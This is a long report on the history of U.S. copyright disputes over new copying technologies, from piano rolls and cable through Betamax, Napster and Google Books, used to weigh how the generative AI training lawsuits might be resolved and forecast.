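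Accounts differ on why White-Smith, the publisher, sued. Cronin, in *Musical Works in Dispute*, points to its worry about sheet music sales. But the House Committee on Patents, in *The House Report 1 on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909), found contracts that suggest another motive. More than 80 music publishers had promised the Aeolian Company, a leading roll maker, the right to make piano rolls of all their songs for at least 35 years, if such a right turned out to exist. In return, Aeolian promised to bring a suit to establish that right. Aeolian's lawyer said it had spent $50,000 on the litigation. A victory for White-Smith would have let Aeolian stop its competitors from making rolls of much of the popular music of the day.

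Congress held its copyright bills until the Court ruled. The House committee then planned to give composers full control over mechanical reproduction, but decided that this would create a "mechanical-music trust" and settled on a compulsory licence instead. A composer could still keep a song off the machines, but once one manufacturer had permission, any other could use the song too. The Act set the price at two cents for each roll or record. The law professor Harry Henn, in a study printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960), calls the licence a compromise to calm fears of an Aeolian monopoly. He also reports that songwriters and piano makers had agreed on two cents before Congress acted, though the record companies thought it too much for cheap records.

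The president signed the Act on March 4, 1909, 21 years after Kennedy lost but only a year after *White-Smith*. It covered only songs published after it took effect, so "Kentucky Babe", from 1897, earned nothing from piano rolls. The royalties were small at first. Even if every roll made in 1902 had carried a new song, two cents each would have totaled at most $30,000, much less than Aeolian had spent on lawyers. The industry had grown by 1909, but the comparison suggests that Aeolian cared mainly about controlling the market.

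### Cable television

Early cable companies put up tall antennas where reception was poor and ran wires to homes. One of them, Fortnightly, served two towns in the hills of West Virginia. In 1960 it carried five stations from cities 52 to 82 miles away and charged customers up to $5 a month. United Artists, which had licensed its films to those stations but not to Fortnightly, sued.

The 1909 copyright statute was still in force, and it gave owners the right to perform their works in public. It predated television, so the judges had to decide whether a cable company "performs" a film when it passes on a broadcast. United Artists won at trial and on appeal, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968). Justice Stewart reasoned that broadcasters perform and viewers do not, and that a cable system mostly helps viewers receive a signal,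 as a household antenna does. A use outside the rights listed in the statute did not infringe, so Fortnightly owed nothing.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered cable again in *Teleprompter Corp. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc* (1974), a case that CBS and other programme makers had brought in 1964. The facts were less favourable to cable this time. One Teleprompter system imported signals from more than 450 miles away, beyond the reach of any local antenna, and some cable companies had begun to sell advertising and make their own programmes. Six justices still found no performance. Stewart acknowledged that cable was changing the business, but held that this did not create liability. He noted that advertisers paid for a programme's whole audience, so copyright owners could still earn money from distant viewers.

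Congress took much longer to act than it had in 1909. It began work on a new copyright statute in 1955, and in 1967 the House removed the cable provision from the bill before passing it. Congress passed the new Act in 1976, 16 years after the Fortnightly dispute began. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *ABC v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014) that one of the Act's primary purposes was to overturn the cable rulings. Under the Act, retransmission counts as a performance, but a cable system that pays a statutory royalty may carry broadcast programmes without asking each owner for permission. The studios and other programme owners divide the royalties.

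### Photocopying

In *Williams & Wilkins v. United States*, a publisher of medical journals sued the government because librarians at the National Institutes of Health photocopied articles for researchers. In 1973 the Court of Claims ruled four to three that this was fair use. The Supreme Court split four to four in 1975, which left the ruling in place but set no precedent. The Berkeley copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson follows the dispute from there in her lecture *Generative AI* (2025). In the transcript, Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), she remarks that researchers came within one vote of having to pay for every photocopy. A table of past cases would record a win for the copier without showing how close the case was.

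Educators and librarians wanted a broad exemption in the 1976 Act, and publishers wanted a licence for every copy. Congress exempted some library copying for research and left most of the rest to fair use. A national commission then concluded that publishers were doing well enough without a compulsory licence, though it hoped that a voluntary system would develop. The Copyright Clearance Center, which opened in 1978, provided such a system for part of the market by selling companies permission to photocopy articles from many publishers at once.

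The Center later helped publishers win in court. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), which Alsup relied on in *Bartz*, the appeals court in New York rejected fair use for the oil company's photocopied journal articles. Texaco was a business, unlike the National Institutes of Health, and it could easily have bought a licence. In *Williams & Wilkins*, the judges had refused to assume that a library owed a fee just because the publisher was willing to charge one. By 1994 companies were routinely paying such fees, so an unlicensed copy cost publishers income. Lawyers in the AI cases argue over the growing trade in training licences because it could likewise show that unlicensed copying costs copyright owners income.

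The *Texaco* ruling did not mean that everyone had to pay publishers for copying. Publishers won against a copy shop that sold packets of readings to students, but mostly lost when they sued a university over book chapters it had posted online for its courses.

| Fight | Who won in court | Lasting arrangement | Years | Who was paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player pianos | Roll makers (1888, 1908) | Compulsory licence, 1909 | 21 | Composers and music publishers |
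| Cable television | Cable companies (1968, 1974), after early losses | Compulsory licence, 1976 | 16 | Programme owners |
| Photocopying | Libraries (1973, 1975), then publishers (1994) | Library exemption, fair use and voluntary licences | 21, from the first ruling | Publishers, mainly by businesses and copy shops |

### Do the old conditions hold?

*Compulsory License and AI Copyright* (2026), a commentator's blog post, draws the usual inference from this history, which is that owners want control over a new use and courts and Congress generally give them compensation instead. The player piano and cable fights fit that pattern, but photocopying fits it poorly because each side won at least one case and Congress never imposed a licence.

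There is also a selection effect. Piano rolls and cable are well-known examples because Congress acted. Samuelson mentions two proposals that failed: a levy to legalise file sharing and a Copyright Office plan to license digitised books. A forecaster who counts only the licences Congress enacted will conclude that Congress always enacts them.

The 1909 and 1976 licences are a good guide to the AI lawsuits only if the conditions behind them still hold. In both fights, the owners had lost because the statute gave them no right over the new use, so any royalty was an improvement. AI developers, however, do make copies, and the law now counts something as a copy even if people need a machine to read it. OpenAI's argument that model weights are only strings of numbers therefore can't succeed just because people can't read the weights, although Apollo's defence of its piano rolls succeeded for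 that reason.

The AI cases depend on fair use instead, and that changes who would want a compulsory licence. If developers lose, owners will be able to refuse permission and claim statutory damages. They will then have little reason to accept a fixed price, and it is developers who would ask Congress for help. If developers win, owners will be in about the same position as composers in 1908, but their case will be harder to make. Day never considered whether the rolls harmed composers, while a court that finds fair use today will have weighed the harm to owners first, and opponents of a licence will quote its findings.

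The old uses were also easy to price. Each piano roll usually carried one song, so a manufacturer owed two cents per roll and knew whom to pay. Composers could demand a sworn monthly count of the rolls made. An AI model is trained on a vast number of works, and no one knows how much each contributes to its value. To set a royalty for training, Congress would have to choose a total payment and a way to divide it. Samuelson doubts that sending 50 cents, or even $50, to each of so many owners would be worth the administrative cost.

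The copyright owners likely to be paid for AI training are not well organised. In 1909 a few dozen publishers controlled much of the popular music, and in 1976 the film studios and networks were also easy to find. The owners of AI training data include nearly everyone who has posted anything online. Outside music, the United States has few organisations that could collect and distribute the money, and Samuelson thinks the Copyright Clearance Center probably lacks the rights to license on the scale developers need. Authors and publishers may also disagree over which of them owns the training rights, because older book contracts do not mention AI.

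Finally, Congress has to be willing to legislate. In November 2025 Samuelson called the present Congress "completely dysfunctional" and saw no chance that it would pass a compulsory licence for AI. The administration's support for the developers in court also suggests that such a licence is unlikely.

If a statute came 16 to 21 years after the first generative AI suits, it would arrive around 2040. Two cases are far too few to rely on for that date, but they are a good reason to give a compulsory licence a low probability on any question that closes before 2030. A forecaster should probably raise the estimate if the Supreme Court decides an AI training case, since the 1909 Act came so soon after *White-Smith*.

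### The case for and against a licence for AI

The argument from fairness is that developers have built very valuable products out of other people's work and have generally paid them nothing. Samuelson, who is sympathetic to fair use, concedes that copyright owners have a point. She is not persuaded that a company should pay nothing because it copied billions of works, when it would have had to pay for copying a few.

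Supporters can also argue that a compulsory licence would let developers keep training without negotiating with millions of owners or risking ruinous damages. Some European scholars suggest a charge for using works in training. Others would tax the sale of AI services and share the proceeds among copyright owners. This avoids counting individual works but leaves the problem of dividing the money.

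Many copyright owners dislike compulsory licensing because they could no longer refuse to license their work. The Authors Guild, the main publishers' association and the Copyright Office prefer voluntary collective licensing. Samuelson notes that owners may need an antitrust exemption before they can set prices together.

Critics on the other side say that developers should not have to pay for a fair use, and that a required payment would protect the largest companies. A company that trained its models before the licence took effect would have got its data for free, while newcomers would have to pay. Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, argue more broadly that weakening the limits on copyright for AI would probably strengthen Big Tech.

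Fear of monopoly was the main argument for a compulsory licence in 1909, but it is now an argument against one. The effect on competition depends largely on how the payment works. The 1909 rate of two cents a roll did not keep small manufacturers out, because they paid only for what they made. A large fee due before training begins would be a serious barrier to a startup, but a share of revenue would be a much smaller one. Congress was worried in 1909 about exclusive private contracts. If copyright owners win in court and then sign exclusive deals with two or three developers, a compulsory licence could again look like the way to keep the market open.

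### Did past fears prove false?

Others now use Sousa's essay to make a different argument, that people always panic about new technology and are always wrong. EFF (2026) compares his warnings to those of portrait painters who feared the camera, and urges courts to reject the market dilution theory.

*What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and ‘Market Floods’* (Slater and Sinnreich, 2025) concludes that new technology often enlarges a market and makes whatever remains scarce more valuable. Derek Slater spent 15 years on Google's public policy team, and Aram Sinnreich is a professor of communication and a musician. They begin with a fifteenth-century friar who complained that printers were flooding Venice with cheap, indecent books. Later, publishers feared that paperbacks would ruin serious authors, but those authors earned extra income by selling paperback rights. The musicians'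 union feared synthesizers and drum machines, but musicians used them to make records more cheaply. By one estimate, more music now comes out in a day than in all of 1989, yet investors pay high prices for old song catalogues.

This is an economic claim, and it is little help in predicting who wins lawsuits. The roll makers beat White-Smith because of the meaning of "copy", and Stewart refused to base liability on cable's effect on the industry. In *Texaco* the publishers won by showing lost licence fees, without having to show that photocopying would destroy them. The economic history matters more in a fair use case, where judges consider market harm. But a judge will still want evidence about the plaintiffs' own market, which the history of paperbacks can't provide.

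The economic claim also has weaknesses. Sousa is a poor example of a failed forecaster, partly because his modern critics misreport him. EFF says he predicted the end of composition, and Slater and Sinnreich say he predicted the end of live music. He expected amateurs to disappear but professional performers to survive, and neither piece gives any figures on amateur playing. He did warn that composers might stop writing, but only if nobody paid them, and three years later Congress made the manufacturers pay. Composers collected royalties in the music business that flourished afterwards, so its success can't show that they would have done as well without them.

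A growing market can also hide losses for particular people. Printing greatly benefited readers and authors, but it ended hand-copying as an ordinary trade. Paperbacks and piano rolls brought existing authors' and composers' work to new buyers, whereas a language model can produce a competing novel without adding to the sales of any existing one.

Synthesizers and cheap digital recording are closer comparisons to generative AI because they increased the supply of new works. For these, Slater and Sinnreich's best evidence is the value of catalogues by stars such as the Red Hot Chili Peppers. But Chhabria, whom they are answering, was worried about unknown writers. Testing his theory would require finding out how little-known musicians' incomes changed as the supply of new music grew.

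## What happened with video recorders, format shifting and Napster?

Congress settled the cable dispute in the 1976 Act but gave little thought to people who copied things at home. The first test case came three weeks after the Act passed, on November 11, 1976, when Universal Studios sued Sony over the Betamax video recorder. Since then, copyright owners have kept suing companies that help people copy and share, winning some of the best-known cases and losing others. Commentators on AI usually argue from just one of these cases.

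### How close Sony came to losing

Universal, joined by Disney, argued that viewers infringed copyright when they taped films off the air, and that Sony, which copied no programmes itself, was responsible because it had sold them the Betamax recorder. Lawyers call this secondary liability, meaning that one party is liable for another's infringement. Universal's lawyers thought they needed to sue a viewer as well, so they chose William Griffiths, a client of their firm who owned a Betamax, and got his permission first. Litman (2015), in *Campbell at 21/Sony at 31*, adds that Universal never expected any money from him.

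Much of the trial was about how people used the machine. Both sides surveyed several hundred owners in 1978 and found that most recorded a programme to watch it once at a later time, which the lawyers called time-shifting. About 7% of the use was for sports, and the professional leagues testified that they didn't mind. The studios offered expert opinion about future losses, but the judge found that they had not shown any likely harm, and Sony won in 1979. Two years later the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, reversed the decision. It read the new statute as forbidding every copy that Congress had not expressly exempted, and held Sony, its advertising agency and the shops liable.

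The Supreme Court hears a case only if at least four justices vote to take it, and exactly four voted to take this one. One was Harry Blackmun, who wanted the studios to win. Patry (2005), in *Justice Blackmun and Sony*, points out that if Blackmun had voted no, the ruling he favoured would have stood. Another was Sandra Day O'Connor, whose clerk had suggested leaving the problem to Congress for the time being, according to Disruptive Competition Project's *The O'Connor Papers*.

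After the first argument, in January 1983, a majority of the justices, six to three by Patry's count, planned to uphold the Ninth Circuit. Blackmun began writing the Court's opinion, while John Paul Stevens sent his colleagues an argument for Sony that he thought the lawyers had not developed properly. One justice, evidently O'Connor, offered to stay with Blackmun if he accepted the trial judge's findings on harm and agreed to protect devices "capable" of substantial lawful use. He made some changes but refused to go further. "Five votes are not that important to me," he wrote on June 28, and he lost his majority. The justices heard the case again in October. On January 17, 1984, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, and Blackmun's draft became the dissent.

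In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), Justice Stevens borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, a company that sells a copying device is not liable for buyers' infringement if the device is capable of substantial uses that don't infringe. Time-shifting, which means recording a program to watch later, was such a use, partly because many copyright owners did not object to it and partly because he considered it fair use even when they did. He presumed that private, noncommercial copying was fair unless the copyright owner could show that harm was likely.

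A tally of past cases would count *Sony*, like *Williams & Wilkins*, simply as a win for the copying side. That is fine in a large sample, where lucky wins and unlucky losses roughly cancel out, but misleading in a small one. If a forecaster relies on four famous cases and the copiers won two of them, a different vote by O'Connor would move the base rate from 50% to 25%. With 200 cases, it would move the rate by half a percentage point. In early 1983, anyone who had seen the justices' private notes would have bet heavily against Sony. The case is rather poor evidence that judges favour new copying technology, though it is good evidence that they divide over it.

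The ruling probably mattered less to viewers than to the companies. Between the 1981 and 1984 decisions, Congress held seven hearings and considered nine bills on home taping. Litman reports that both the studios' and the manufacturers' bills protected people who taped at home, but the studios also wanted a royalty on recorders and blank tapes. If Blackmun had kept his majority, Americans would probably have gone on taping and paid a little more for recorders and tapes.

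The studios lost and then made a fortune from home video, and people often cite this as a reason for copyright owners to welcome new technology. Copyhype calls this story a fable. The story is weak in at least one way, because the studios earned that fortune largely from tapes they chose to release, and home taping paid them nothing. Stevens's opinion lists prerecorded tapes among the markets the studios were already using.

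Stevens's reasoning also helps AI developers less than Sony's victory does. He presumed that commercial copying was unfair, and developers copy for profit. The Supreme Court dropped that presumption in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) and told judges to ask how transformative a use is. Developers have a much stronger claim to transformative use than a viewer with a video recorder would have had.

### Copying music you already own

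Record companies worried about digital tape recorders, and after years of lobbying they reached a deal with the manufacturers, which Congress enacted as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Makers of digital recorders had to build in a copy control and pay a royalty on machines and blank media. Record companies, performers, composers and music publishers shared the royalties. In return, members of Congress insisted on protecting consumers who copied music for their own use. Litman notes that the copyright owners thought they were giving up little, since *Sony* had already made such copying look lawful.

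The Act covered very little of what came next. Digital Audio Tape, the format that had caused the alarm, never became popular. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a pocket device that played MP3 files copied from a computer. The record companies' trade association, the RIAA, sued because Diamond had neither paid the royalty nor installed the copy control. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Diamond. The judges reasoned that the Act applied to devices that copy from digital music recordings, and that a computer's hard drive doesn't count as one because it also holds programs and other data. They added, with plain approval, that Rio owners were only "space-shifting" music they already had. But Diamond won because of a statutory definition, so *RIAA v. Diamond* is weak evidence about fair use.

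MP3.com, a start-up, tried to offer much the same convenience online. In January 2000 it launched My.MP3.com, which let subscribers listen to their own CDs from any computer with an internet connection. Uploading an album over a dial-up modem was very slow, so the company bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them onto its servers. Subscribers could play MP3.com's copy of a CD after putting their own disc into the computer for a few seconds to prove ownership, or after buying the CD from a partner shop.

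The record companies sued the same month. In *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3.com, Inc.* (2000), Judge Jed Rakoff of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that all four fair use factors weighed against the company and called its defence "indefensible". He wrote that the service might be innovative but was not transformative, because it only sent the same recordings through another medium. MP3.com had also copied creative works in full. The company argued that it could only increase CD sales, because nobody could use the service without a CD. Rakoff answered that extra CD sales did not entitle it to take over the further market of online listening, where the copyright owners had already begun to sign licences.

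In September he set damages at $25,000 per CD. MP3.com admitted to copying at most 4,700 of Universal's CDs, while Universal claimed about 10,000. The law professor Landau calculated that the company therefore faced damages of $118 million to $250 million. The other four major record companies had already settled, for around $20 million each according to Pinsent Masons or $30 million each according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *MP3 Ruling*. In November Rakoff awarded Universal $53.4 million, including legal fees. At $25,000 per CD, that would cover about 2,100 CDs, fewer than half the number MP3.com had admitted to copying, which suggests that the two sides had negotiated the figure. According to the announcement, *Universal Music Group Grants MP3.com License for My.MP3.com Service* (2000), MP3.com would not appeal and Universal was licensing its recordings to the service. The five payments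 totaled roughly $133 million to $173 million.

A Rio owner could therefore copy a CD, but MP3.com could not copy the same CD for that person. One reason is that the courts were deciding different questions. The RIAA had asked for a royalty under the 1992 Act, and nobody had asked the Ninth Circuit to decide whether Diamond or its customers infringed. The copying also differed. A Rio owner copied their own disc and kept the result, while MP3.com bought discs, copied them before any subscriber asked, and used one file to serve everyone who owned the album, hoping to sell advertising. Nobody sells individuals a licence to copy their own CDs at home, so copyright owners lose no fee they could realistically collect when someone does. Companies that wanted to stream music, however, were starting to pay for permission, so Rakoff had a market to protect.

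*Capitol Records v. ReDigi* shows that designing a product carefully around copyright law may do little to protect a company. The owner of a used CD may sell it, because copyright law lets people resell a copy they bought. In 2011 ReDigi opened a marketplace for second-hand music files. Its software moved a song to the company's server in small pieces and deleted each piece from the seller's computer as it went, so that only one complete file was supposed to exist at any time. ReDigi was already bankrupt in December 2018, when the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, held that the file on the server was a new copy and that selling it was not a resale of the old one. The judges also rejected fair use, because a used file is as good as a new one and competes with it directly.

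From October 2014, British regulations allowed people to make private copies of music, films and books they had bought. European law permitted such an exception only if copyright owners received fair compensation or the harm to them was minimal. The government decided against a levy, reasoning that sellers already charged a little more because they knew buyers would make copies. Musicians' organisations challenged the exception in court. In June 2015 a High Court judge found that ministers lacked the evidence for that conclusion, and in July he quashed the exception. People presumably kept copying their CDs, as they had before it was legal. A forecaster in 2014 would have needed very different probabilities for whether private copying would still be lawful two years later and whether people would still be doing it.

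### Napster, Grokster and Cox

Napster launched in 1999. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Gimme Some Music* explains that its servers kept an index of the MP3 files on users' computers, while the files passed directly from one user to another. In *What’s Past Is Prologue*, a panel discussion among people who worked on copyright in those years, Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues (2025) recall that Napster spread so fast because a CD cost about $19 and listeners who wanted one song could rarely buy just that song.

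The record companies won an injunction against Napster in 2000, and the Ninth Circuit upheld most of it in February 2001. Napster relied on *Sony* and *Diamond*, but the judges said that people who time-shifted or space-shifted kept the copy for themselves, whereas Napster's users offered theirs to millions of strangers. The users were therefore infringing, and the judges held Napster responsible on two grounds. It knew about particular infringing files and kept helping people find them, and it profited from users it could have blocked. Napster had continuing contact with its users through the index it ran every day, whereas Sony's only contact with its customers had been at the sale.

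Napster could not filter songs well enough to satisfy the trial judge. It shut down in July 2001 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Another company later revived the name as a licensed service. Apple opened its iTunes store in 2003 and sold single songs for 99 cents. But file sharing continued on other networks, and the record companies began suing individual users, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Copyright Laws and Cases*.

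The companies behind the newer programs, such as Grokster, kept no central index and couldn't see what people were sharing. A trial judge and then the Ninth Circuit ruled in their favour, following *Sony*, so anyone who had predicted a repeat of Napster was wrong at first. In June 2005 the Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice Souter left the *Sony* rule in place but added that a company is liable if it encourages people to infringe. There was strong evidence that Grokster and its co-defendant StreamCast had done so. They had courted former Napster users, made no attempt to filter, and earned more from advertising the more people shared. Grokster closed that November.

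Bill Rosenblatt, who moderated the panel, counts 11 years from Napster's launch to 2010, when a court shut down LimeWire, the last big file-sharing service. He found that the law took even longer to settle around every other technology that disrupted recorded music. Eleven years from ChatGPT's launch would be late 2033. The comparison is a useful warning against expecting the AI litigation to end quickly, but it depends on Rosenblatt's judgment of when the law had settled. The Supreme Court has since changed the law on file sharing again.

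The later case concerned Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after learning that they were pirating music. Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* reports that in 2019 a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion for more than 10,000 works, or almost $100,000 each. An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices, while Sotomayor and Jackson agreed only with the result.

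Thomas held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. The copyright owner must show that the provider induced the infringement or "sold a service tailored to infringement" (opinion quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). Knowing about the infringement is no longer enough, which removes much of the first ground on which Napster lost. A court today might still find that Napster had tailored its service to infringement.

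| Case | Who made the copies | Claim against the company | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sony* (1984) | Viewers | Secondary liability | Company won, 5–4 |
| *Diamond* (1999) | Rio owners | Unpaid royalty, no copy control | Company won |
| *MP3.com* (2000) | The company | Direct infringement | Company lost |
| *Napster* (2001) | Users | Secondary liability | Company lost |
| *Grokster* (2005) | Users | Secondary liability | Company lost, 9–0 |
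| *ReDigi* (2018) | The company's system | Mainly direct infringement | Company lost |
| *Cox* (2026) | Subscribers | Secondary liability | Company won, 9–0 |

The Supreme Court heard three of these cases and overturned the appeals court every time, which is worth remembering when a court of appeals rules on generative AI. Companies that made the copies themselves lost both of their cases, while those accused of secondary liability won two of four. These are far too few cases to give a base rate, but the difference is a reason to ask who made the copy before choosing a precedent.

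### Is MP3.com a warning to AI companies?

Soon after the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and the law professor James Grimmelmann responded to a widely shared claim that the newspaper had almost no chance. In Understanding AI's *Why The New York Times might win its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*, they argued that it might win, and noted that MP3.com had tried harder than Napster to obey the law and had still lost badly in court.

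The main argument is that scale matters. A person may copy one CD, but a company that copied tens of thousands for a commercial service lost in court. Similarly, a scientist might fairly photocopy an article, but Texaco could not do it for hundreds of scientists. AI researchers got used to copying freely in universities, and many assumed they could continue at a company. It is therefore risky to infer that a model may learn from a million books because a human may learn from one.

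Lee and Grimmelmann also thought licensing would matter a good deal. MP3.com and Texaco lost when copyright owners were already selling licences for similar uses, whereas Google, which had scanned library books for a search engine, won when almost nobody was selling any. Lee and Grimmelmann expected each new training licence to strengthen the owners' case. The trial judges in the AI cases have since disagreed on this point.

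Finally, they suggested that judges tend to look for ways to protect a product they find valuable. Rakoff saw little value in MP3.com, but ChatGPT already had tens of millions of users. Lee and Grimmelmann thought judges would be reluctant to shut it down and could instead award modest damages or press the parties to settle. They warned that OpenAI could lose but did not predict that it would.

MP3.com is a better guide than *Sony* or *Napster* in one respect, because AI developers, like MP3.com, make copies themselves. A developer can't defend its training copies by saying that it only sold a tool, and *Cox* doesn't help with those copies either.

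*Cox* could matter a great deal for claims over outputs. If the judge in the lyrics case accepts Anthropic's argument that its users are responsible for the outputs, the user is the infringer and the developer's liability is secondary. The publishers would then have to prove inducement, or show that a general chatbot is a service tailored to infringement, which looks very hard. If the judge decides that the developer makes the output, *Cox* is irrelevant. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* lists generative AI services among the businesses the decision may affect. *Cox* should raise a forecaster's estimate that developers will escape some claims over outputs, but should not change the estimate for training.

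MP3.com is a worse guide on what users receive, because its subscribers got complete songs. Rakoff treated this as important. In a footnote he set aside the reverse engineering cases because those software companies had copied in order to develop a new product, and MP3.com had not. AI developers can argue that they, too, copy to develop a new product. Alsup's ruling on the scanned print books also suggests that what users receive matters, since Anthropic, like MP3.com, had bought its originals and copied them whole, but kept the copies to itself.

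Lee and Grimmelmann replied that the *Times* had filed 100 examples of GPT-4 producing long, nearly exact passages from its articles, and that judges tend to consider training and outputs together. Google could promise that its users would never see more than snippets, but OpenAI could only call the copying a rare bug. The comparison with MP3.com therefore gets stronger as plaintiffs produce more evidence of copied outputs. It was weak in *Bartz*, where the plaintiffs did not allege any, and is stronger in the newspaper and lyrics cases.

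The defendants also differed greatly in wealth. MP3.com's five payments equalled 36% to 47% of the roughly $372 million that Universal's parent paid for the company the following May (Vivendi Universal, 2001). Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was under 1% of the $183 billion at which investors had just valued it, based on figures in *Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (Nolan, 2025). At Rakoff's $25,000 per work, the same list of books would have cost Anthropic about $12 billion.

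Money also affects which precedents exist. MP3.com gave up its appeal, so no higher court ever reviewed Rakoff's view of fair use. Litman writes that copyright owners have sued some new businesses into bankruptcy before anyone could determine whether those businesses were legal. Sony could afford to keep fighting after it lost in 1981, and by the time it won, about four million people owned a Betamax. OpenAI, Google and Meta can also afford to keep fighting after a loss. A small AI start-up can't, so its lawsuit could realistically end as MP3.com's did, regardless of how a higher court might have ruled.

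### Was the Anthropic settlement a "Napster to iTunes" moment?

The phrase comes from Cecilia Ziniti, a lawyer who founded a legal AI company. She told Nolan that the *Bartz* settlement would start a move towards licensed training data, much as the music industry had adapted to digital distribution. She cited OpenAI's deals with news publishers, including Axel Springer and Vox, as evidence that such licensing is practical.

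Annemarie Bridy, senior copyright counsel at Google, rejected a similar comparison on Rosenblatt's panel. She argued that file sharing was not transformative, created no new works and had one narrow use, whereas AI has thousands. Google is a defendant in these lawsuits, and its opponents dispute that AI training is transformative. Her point about new works can also help the copyright owners. Bobby Rosenbloum, a lawyer who negotiates licences for music services, observed that earlier technologies threatened the way content reached people, while generative AI threatens the content itself. Napster's users still wanted the record companies' songs, but a listener who is happy with a machine-made song may not, and that loss is closer to market dilution than to piracy.

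A more basic problem with the iTunes comparison is that Apple needed licences to sell songs, because by 2003 the record companies had a ruling that let them refuse permission, whereas Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training and the company paid only for the books it had pirated. Under his ruling, another developer can avoid the same bill by buying one copy of each book and scanning it. That costs far less than $3,000 a title, and the author gets at most an ordinary royalty. Grimmelmann called Anthropic's deal a "modest settlement" because it left the other copyright questions open.

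Apple's product was also as easy to price as a piano roll, because each customer paid for a particular song. But Rosenbloum expects any division of royalties from generative AI to be somewhat arbitrary.

Generative music is a better match. When Universal settled with Udio, it took a payment for past use and licensed future use, as it had with MP3.com in November 2000. Howie Singer, a former Warner executive who advises the RIAA, expects record companies to be more willing to make deals now than in 1999. CD sales were at their peak then, so the companies saw little reason to change. Now streaming growth is slowing in rich countries.

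But a licence did not save MP3.com. Vivendi sold it to the technology publisher CNET in 2003, and Stereophile's *The Day the Music Died* reports that CNET planned to wipe its servers, stranding some 250,000 independent artists who had put their music there. Whether an AI music start-up will sign licences is therefore a separate forecasting question from whether it will still be running three years later.

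## Does Google Books predict the outcome for AI training?

MP3.com copied tens of thousands of CDs without permission and lost in court within months. Google scanned more than 20 million books without asking the owners of those still in copyright, and it won after ten years. AI developers prefer to be compared with Google, and their lawyers rely heavily on its victory. But for several years the parties in that case were heading for a very different result, which people who cite it tend to overlook.

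### Ten years in court

In 2004 Google announced that it would scan books from several large research libraries. It made an image of each book, extracted the text and built an index, so that anyone could search for a word and see which books used it. Searchers could also see up to three "snippets" of a book, each about an eighth of a page. The Authors Guild and several authors sued in September 2005, and a group of publishers sued soon after. Google's main defence was fair use.

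The parties began to negotiate in the autumn of 2006 and announced a $125 million settlement in October 2008. The amended version of November 2009 went far beyond search, allowing Google to sell subscriptions to the whole collection and online access to single books, and to run advertising on their pages. Copyright owners would get 63% of the revenue through a new registry. For past scanning, Google would pay at least $60 per book, about a fiftieth of what Anthropic later paid per book. Google would need permission to display a book still in print, but could display an out-of-print book unless the owner objected.

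In late 2009, forecasters had good reason to expect this settlement to take effect. Both sides wanted it, each version had received preliminary approval, and judges approve most class settlements that get that far. But hundreds of class members objected, and about 6,800 opted out. Amazon and Microsoft also objected, and the Justice Department raised concerns. *The Amended Google Book Settlement*, a commentary from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, describes more than 13 months of "waiting and speculation" after the February 2010 hearing.

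In March 2011, Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement, although he found that most of the usual tests favoured it (Chin, 2011, *The Authors Guild et al v Google Inc*). The authors had sued over scanning and snippets, but the settlement would have let Google sell whole books, which Google's lawyer admitted the company would not have tried to defend. It would also have bound copyright owners who never replied, including the owners of "orphan" books, whom nobody can find. Chin thought Congress should decide what happens to orphan books. The Regulatory Review's *Federal Judge Rejects Amended Google Books Settlement* (2011) stresses his worry that Google would gain a "de facto monopoly" over them.

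LLRX's *A Guide For the Perplexed Part IV* argues that the settlement ultimately failed because so many class members disliked it, and that its scope was not the legal ground for rejecting it. If that is right, a more popular deal could license future AI training for a whole class of authors. But the two explanations are hard to separate because many of the objections were about scope. The Justice Department told Chin that the parties could use a class action to settle claims over past scanning, but not to set up a new business. The *Bartz* settlement stayed within that limit because it paid for past copying and granted no licence. A lasting licence for AI training is therefore unlikely to come from a class action, and more likely to come from private deals like those in music.

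The publishers settled privately with Google in 2012, but the authors continued their suit. Chin certified them as a class, but in 2013 the appeals court set that decision aside and told him to consider fair use first. That November he ruled for Google. In 2011 he had accused the company of "wholesale, blatant copying", and anyone who took that as a hint about fair use would have been wrong. The appeals court upheld his ruling in October 2015. The Authors Guild's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015) complained to the Supreme Court that Google had in effect paid the libraries with digital copies. The Court refused to hear the case in April 2016.

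The forecasts in this table are reconstructions, and hindsight has probably made them look tidier than they would have been.

| Date | A reasonable forecast | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2005 | Close to even: an image search engine had won in California, but MP3.com and Texaco had lost in New York | A year later the parties began settlement talks |
| Late 2009 | The settlement will very probably take effect | Chin rejected it after 16 months |
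| Spring 2011 | The parties will agree on a narrower deal | Only the publishers settled |
| Summer 2013 | Google will probably win on fair use | It won twice |
| Early 2016 | The Supreme Court will refuse the case, as it refuses nearly all | It refused |

A forecaster would have been most confident, and most wrong, about the Google Books settlement. Google eventually won, but it ended up with less than the settlement had offered. It may run its search tool, but it may not sell the books without permission. The authors got nothing for the scanning, and readers still can't open most of the out-of-print books it scanned.

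### Why Google won

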